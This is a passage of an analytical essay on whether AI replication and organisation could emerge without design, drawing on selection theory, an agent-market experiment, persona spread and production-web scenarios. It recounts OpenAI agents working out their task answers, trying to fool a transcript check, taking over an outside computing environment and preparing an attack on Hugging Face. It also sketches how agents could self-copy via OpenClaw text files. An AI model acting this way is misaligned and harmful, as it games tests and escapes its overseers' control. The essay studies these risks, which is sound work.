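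This supports part of Omohundro's argument. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, but they sought access and resources well beyond it. However, they often did not protect themselves. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scoring system. One hesitated because it still had a very large computing budget, then agreed after other agents urged it to. It had already seen an answer that it thought would disqualify it, and reasoned that its chances might be close to zero.

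These sacrifices also show that a group can learn from experiments that a single agent cannot, because the experiment ends the run of the agent that tries it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long run. The advantage of cooperation is less clear in ordinary searching. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for software flaws together, they found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the code that both had searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text processed.

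The organisation was also wrong about its main problem. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers to all their tasks, but they did not rely on them because they believed a scoring system would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never installed.

How far this organisation was undesigned depends on what counts as design. Nobody planned the message board or the attack, but people contributed a great deal to both:

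- OpenAI launched the agents together, with budgets that let some of them run for days.
- The agents shared a package store that did not keep its users apart.
- According to Anderson, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these tests. It also believes that training agents to work under other agents made them readier to take orders from one another.
- The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

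The agents were therefore ready to cooperate partly because OpenAI had deliberately trained them to. People had provided the means of organising, but the agents used them for a purpose nobody had approved. Here, the agents themselves were the "someone" in the organisation claim.

The group was larger than the critical population of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example, but that figure is only illustrative. These agents were also not trying to increase their numbers. They took over a rented computing environment outside OpenAI and used it to reach the internet and prepare the attack, but they would have needed a model's weights and suitable hardware to run more agents there.

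Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Those that stopped included all eleven agents that investigators picked out as the attack's main coordinators. The group had no way to replace the agents it had lost, and activity on the board fell sharply. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

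The board outlasted most of the agents. OpenAI had already wiped an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the package store after an outage, but agents had started again within two days. After 13 July, new agents found the main board and adopted its system of signed messages. They could carry on from its records without any of the original agents still running, but only because OpenAI had launched more agents.

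## Whether selection and markets could take the designer's place

The agents on OpenAI's message board did not make more agents, but their numbers grew whenever OpenAI launched another batch. The English novelist Samuel Butler thought all machines reproduce in this way, through people who want them for other reasons. He set out the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand.

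### Butler's clover

Butler suggested that usefulness to people selects among machines as natural selection does among plants and animals. People keep making the machines that serve them and stop making the rest, so watches might one day replace clocks entirely. Machines depended on people, but Butler still worried because more people took up the work of tending them every day. He advised destroying every machine immediately, and added that if people found this impossible, they were already enslaved.

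In his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, Butler answered the objection that machines have no reproductive system. Red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody says it has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could likewise be part of the machines'. Another objection was that machines do not produce their own kind, since a machine may make thimbles but a thimble does not make thimbles. Butler replied that many reproductive systems in nature also produce things unlike their producers.

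Butler was partly joking, but the comparison holds in one important respect. A workshop owner who buys a lathe to cut metal helps lathes multiply as a side effect, just as a bee helps clover spread while visiting it for nectar.

The comparison with bees and clover is weaker here because people contribute more to making lathes than bees do to making clover. A clover seed contains the instructions for making clover, whereas a lathe contains no plans for lathes. People make the parts and put them together, which is the work of every unit in von Neumann's machine, and they also keep the plans, which correspond to its tape. People can also decide that there are enough lathes, while bees can't make that decision about clover.

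### The argument from selection

The modern version of Butler's idea rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must leave more copies than others. The variants that are copied most then become more common, whether or not anybody wants them to, as the parasites did in Tierra.

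The Price equation gives the size of the change. If copies resemble their originals exactly, the average value of a trait z changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the number of copies each member leaves, w̄ is its average, and Cov(w, z) measures how far w and z rise and fall together. (A second term covers any tendency of copies to differ from their originals.)

Suppose that 10% of the AI agents on the market spend money without asking their owners first, and that each of these leaves 1.2 copies for every one that a more cautious agent leaves. Under the equation, the incautious agents make up 11.8% of the population after one generation and half of it after about twelve. This could happen even if customers did not want incautious agents and chose them only because they finished sooner.

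Natural selection is extremely slow when the better-adapted line starts out rare, according to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a mathematical comparison of different kinds of evolution. A variant with a 20% advantage that began as one agent in a million would need about 76 generations to reach half the population. That would take 38 years if a generation lasted six months, as with twice-yearly product releases, but about three days if it lasted an hour.

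Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions and that the most influential systems will therefore tend to be selfish. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects competition to drive the process. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will often earn more, and other companies will copy it.

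Hendrycks gives self-preservation as another example. An AI system that is hard to remove from a company's daily work is likely to last longer than one that is easy to switch off. Systems that only appear useful could spread too, because customers and trainers reward what they can see. He also counts imitation as a form of inheritance. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor.

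Lewontin's conditions are loose enough to cover cars and web browsers as well, since these vary, resemble earlier models and sell in different numbers. Meeting the conditions implies that some designs will spread, but whether those designs are selfish depends on what gets an AI system copied.

Hendrycks gives more specific evidence from history. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that its programmers could read. Such programs later gave way to systems that learned for themselves. These played better but were harder to understand, and developers accepted this because they wanted performance. Competition did spread an unwanted property in this case, but being hard to understand is very different from being selfish.

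### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it would therefore be selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many kinds to be gentle and obedient, killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. This selection was at least as harsh as any in the wild, but it produced the opposite of selfishness because that was what the breeders wanted.

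Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody plans which offspring survive. AI engineers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and choose which products to release. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

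Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. An AI system that copied itself without supervision would have "gone feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that feral systems competing for computers and money would be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated systems could be dangerous, because an army could breed them to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight.

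A selfish AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. For selection to be responsible, many generations would each have to become slightly more selfish without their designers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no good reason to expect this.

The reply works against a system that plots from the beginning, but selection can produce unwanted traits without any plotting. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that people can select only for external and visible traits. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. AI developers could likewise get an unwanted trait if it accompanied one they were selecting for.

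### Breeding agents in a market

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the dispute in 2026 with a warning about AI systems that can evolve, and Boudry again disagreed. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) cite this exchange in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* as a sign that theory alone has not settled when or how far AI systems would evolve, and they ran an experiment instead.

Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and received 100 units of currency for answering. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token the agent produced. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one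 with a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

The researchers also ran a control without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
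| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The charges for tokens made the agents briefer but also much worse at arithmetic, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, so selecting for brevity also selected for error. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and nobody told them the rules or how well they had done.

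Selection was strong because agents that used more tokens went bankrupt sooner. An agent using 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round, whereas one using 160 would have lasted until the seventeenth. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent left at the end descended from a single original prompt.

The improvement under random removal could be due to chance, or the model rewording the prompts may have tended to add advice about working carefully, in which case the variation was not neutral. Prompts are well suited to this kind of evolution because an agent normally still works after someone rewords its instructions, whereas Drexler argued that machines evolve poorly because small uncoordinated changes usually break them.

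This result weakens the comparison with dog breeding. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled all the reproduction in their experiment, and they still bred agents with a trait that the market had not paid for. Controlling which agents are copied therefore does not guarantee control over the traits that result. However, they chose the token charge knowing that brevity and accuracy were linked. A real customer would also soon notice an agent that got nine answers in ten wrong, though a less visible fault would be harder to breed out.

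The experiment provides no evidence about growth. The researchers replaced each agent they removed, so the population stayed at 20 whatever the agents did.

### Who controls the copying

Hendrycks and his critics agree about feral machines but disagree about whether competition between companies can produce similar results while people still do the copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will control AI reproduction at first, because they will decide which systems get computing power. But that control could belong to one laboratory with a plan or be spread across thousands of companies that each follow their rivals.

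Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can lead to results that none of the competitors intended. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. The comparison is encouraging where harm is as obvious as a plane crash, but less so if an AI system does its damage slowly or if its owner profits while others are harmed.

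AI systems might also take over the choice of their successors. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution, so it still would not be blind. *More Recent Developments* traces a similar idea to Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, who suggested in 1991 that artificial life might deliberately modify its own design. In the model from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, agents that generate and select their own variants adapt faster than agents that only inherit what their predecessors learned, if learning is effective enough. Such planning would make selfishness less certain, but it would not return control to people.

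### Personas that people pass on

The observed case closest to Butler's clover involves chatbot personalities. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described people whose chatbots had taken on personas that claimed to be conscious and often wrote about spirals. Most cases involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. The users posted texts their chatbots had written, including prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot and prompts meant to restore a persona in a new conversation.

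Nobody at OpenAI designed these personas to spread. Users copied them, presumably because they enjoyed their company or believed the personas deserved to survive. Unlike a lathe, a persona supplied some of the instructions for making another, so it was closer to clover than any machine Butler had seen.

The evidence that the personas reproduced is fairly weak. It comes mainly from what people chose to post online, where it can be hard to tell a user's words from a chatbot's. Nobody counted how many readers tried a prompt, got a similar persona and passed it on, so the reproduction number is unknown. If 1,000 people read each prompt and one in 2,000 did all three, the reproduction number would be 0.5, and the personas would die out.

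Similar personas might also have appeared without copying. Thousands of people were talking to the same model, which could have responded to similar conversations in similar ways. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the posted prompts to fresh chatbots and comparing the results with those of ordinary prompts on the same subjects. They could also trace unusual phrases from one user to another.

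### Agents that copy a few text files

In early 2026 OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents, prompted discussion of replicators that could spread without a human carrier. An OpenClaw agent's character and instructions are only about 50 kilobytes of text. OpenClaw itself is free to download, and the model can stay on its developer's servers. To copy itself, the agent would only need to send that text to another computer and start OpenClaw there.

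Copying the text files is far easier than copying weights. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte and would take about nine days to upload at 10 megabits per second. The text files would take 0.04 seconds. Copies could also vary easily, because agents add notes to their files and can rewrite their own instructions. A population of them could therefore improve both by selection and by deliberate changes.

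But an agent that copies itself without its model depends on whoever runs the model. It has to pay for every use, and the provider can close its account. It could switch to an open-weight model, though in early 2026 those were worse at long tasks. One person who used OpenClaw for research found the agent rather passive because it often stopped to ask permission. Providers might struggle to pick out a replicating agent among their many legitimate customers, but this would matter only if the agent could earn enough to keep running until it became a problem.

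The discussion consisted of arguments and rough estimates and did not report a population of such agents living outside human control. It suggested that some people would help them for money, out of ideology or because they liked the idea of sharing the world with another intelligent species. These people would play the same role as Butler's bees, though some would know what they were spreading.

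### An economy that builds more of itself

Personas and agents still need chips and electricity, which come from industry as a whole, the only system with full closure, meaning that it can produce everything needed to copy itself. If machines replaced the people in industry one job at a time, the result might be a self-sufficient replicator that nobody had set out to build.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how markets might take the designer's place in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that they let it do more of the managing, and the companies that automate fastest beat the rest. Eventually fully automated companies trade mainly with one another, in what Critch called a production web. By the time people realise that these companies are not working for human benefit, it is too late, because everyone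 depends on them. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and breathable air.

In the production web scenario, no individual system has to go wrong in an obvious way or try to multiply. Grey and Segerie (2025) include the scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and describe systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended. The scenario is hypothetical, and for it to happen, owners, courts and governments would all have to fail to stop companies that were visibly destroying the water supply.

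Critch's story does not depend on a particular speed. For that, the research group Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides industrial growth after advanced AI into three stages:

- AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers. Using current physical technology, robots and their factories could then double in number about once a year.
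- Machines that build with molecular precision eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double once.

Forethought's one-year figure assumes that AI can already do all the thinking that industry requires. The figure must also apply to robots, power stations, mines and chip factories alike, or the slowest of them will hold back the rest. A new chip factory now takes several years to build. Robots working day and night under expert direction could plausibly build one faster, but nobody has tested this. The estimate for molecular machines is even more speculative because the technology does not exist.

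### What would keep the robots multiplying

In a market, a robot reproduces if its earnings pay for more robots. Suppose a robot costs $50,000, lasts five years and earns its owner $20,000 a year after electricity and repairs. It earns $100,000 in its lifetime, enough for two new robots. If the owner spends all of it on new robots, the reproduction number is 2. If the owner spends only 40% on them, it is 0.8, and the number of robots falls unless somebody else invests in them.

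Growth also tends to reduce earnings, because once robots are common, each one has less valuable work left to do. If yearly earnings fell to $10,000, even an owner who reinvested everything could only replace each robot as it wore out. If robots then became cheaper, the same earnings would buy additional robots as well as replacements. An owner who only wants more money will still buy more robots if they are the best way to get it.

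Human demand therefore limits growth as well as driving it, since a family with two cars rarely wants ten. In Critch's scenario this limit weakens because companies also buy from each other, and a mining company may want more robots to supply metal to a robot company. For growth to continue without human customers, somebody or something would have to keep reinvesting the proceeds in machines, either for their own sake or to compete with others doing the same.

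### Whether separate purchases are organisation

Cars show how much separate purchases can organise. There are now more than a billion motor vehicles, though nobody set out to put that many on the road. People bought them to get to work or visit relatives, and others opened petrol stations to sell petrol. Nobody coordinated all the mines, refineries and repair shops that keep the vehicles running. Coordination came largely through prices, which made it profitable to supply whatever was short.

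But governments planned the roads, enforced contracts and set safety rules, and a robot economy would rely on much the same things. A defender of the organisation claim can fairly say that markets depend on deliberate organisation and that every purchase is somebody's decision.

But this defence changes the claim. Each buyer organised the purchase of only one car. If all those purchases together count as deliberately organising a billion cars, then deliberate organisation no longer requires that anybody wanted the total, knew about it or could have changed it. The claim would still hold, but it would not rule out an outcome that everybody regretted.

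People can take control of how much of a product is made, even when nobody planned the total. Companies were selling chemicals called CFCs for use in refrigerators and spray cans when scientists found that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Under a treaty signed in 1987, governments phased out nearly all production. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, governments took control of the product's reproduction worldwide, many years after the market had begun to spread it.

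CFCs were a favourable case because there were few producers and they could switch to substitutes. To stop a production web, a government would have to shut down companies that supplied its own food, electricity and weapons, while its rivals might keep theirs running. Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global coordination could hold back such competition, but doubts it will be easy.

Ordinary markets have greatly increased the number of machines without anyone planning the total, but they have not yet produced runaway growth. People still do essential work at almost every stage, and most machines exist because a person wants what they make, so for now a factory that loses its customers soon stops ordering robots. Automated companies that kept buying machines from one another after their human customers had stopped buying would be a much harder test of the organisation claim.
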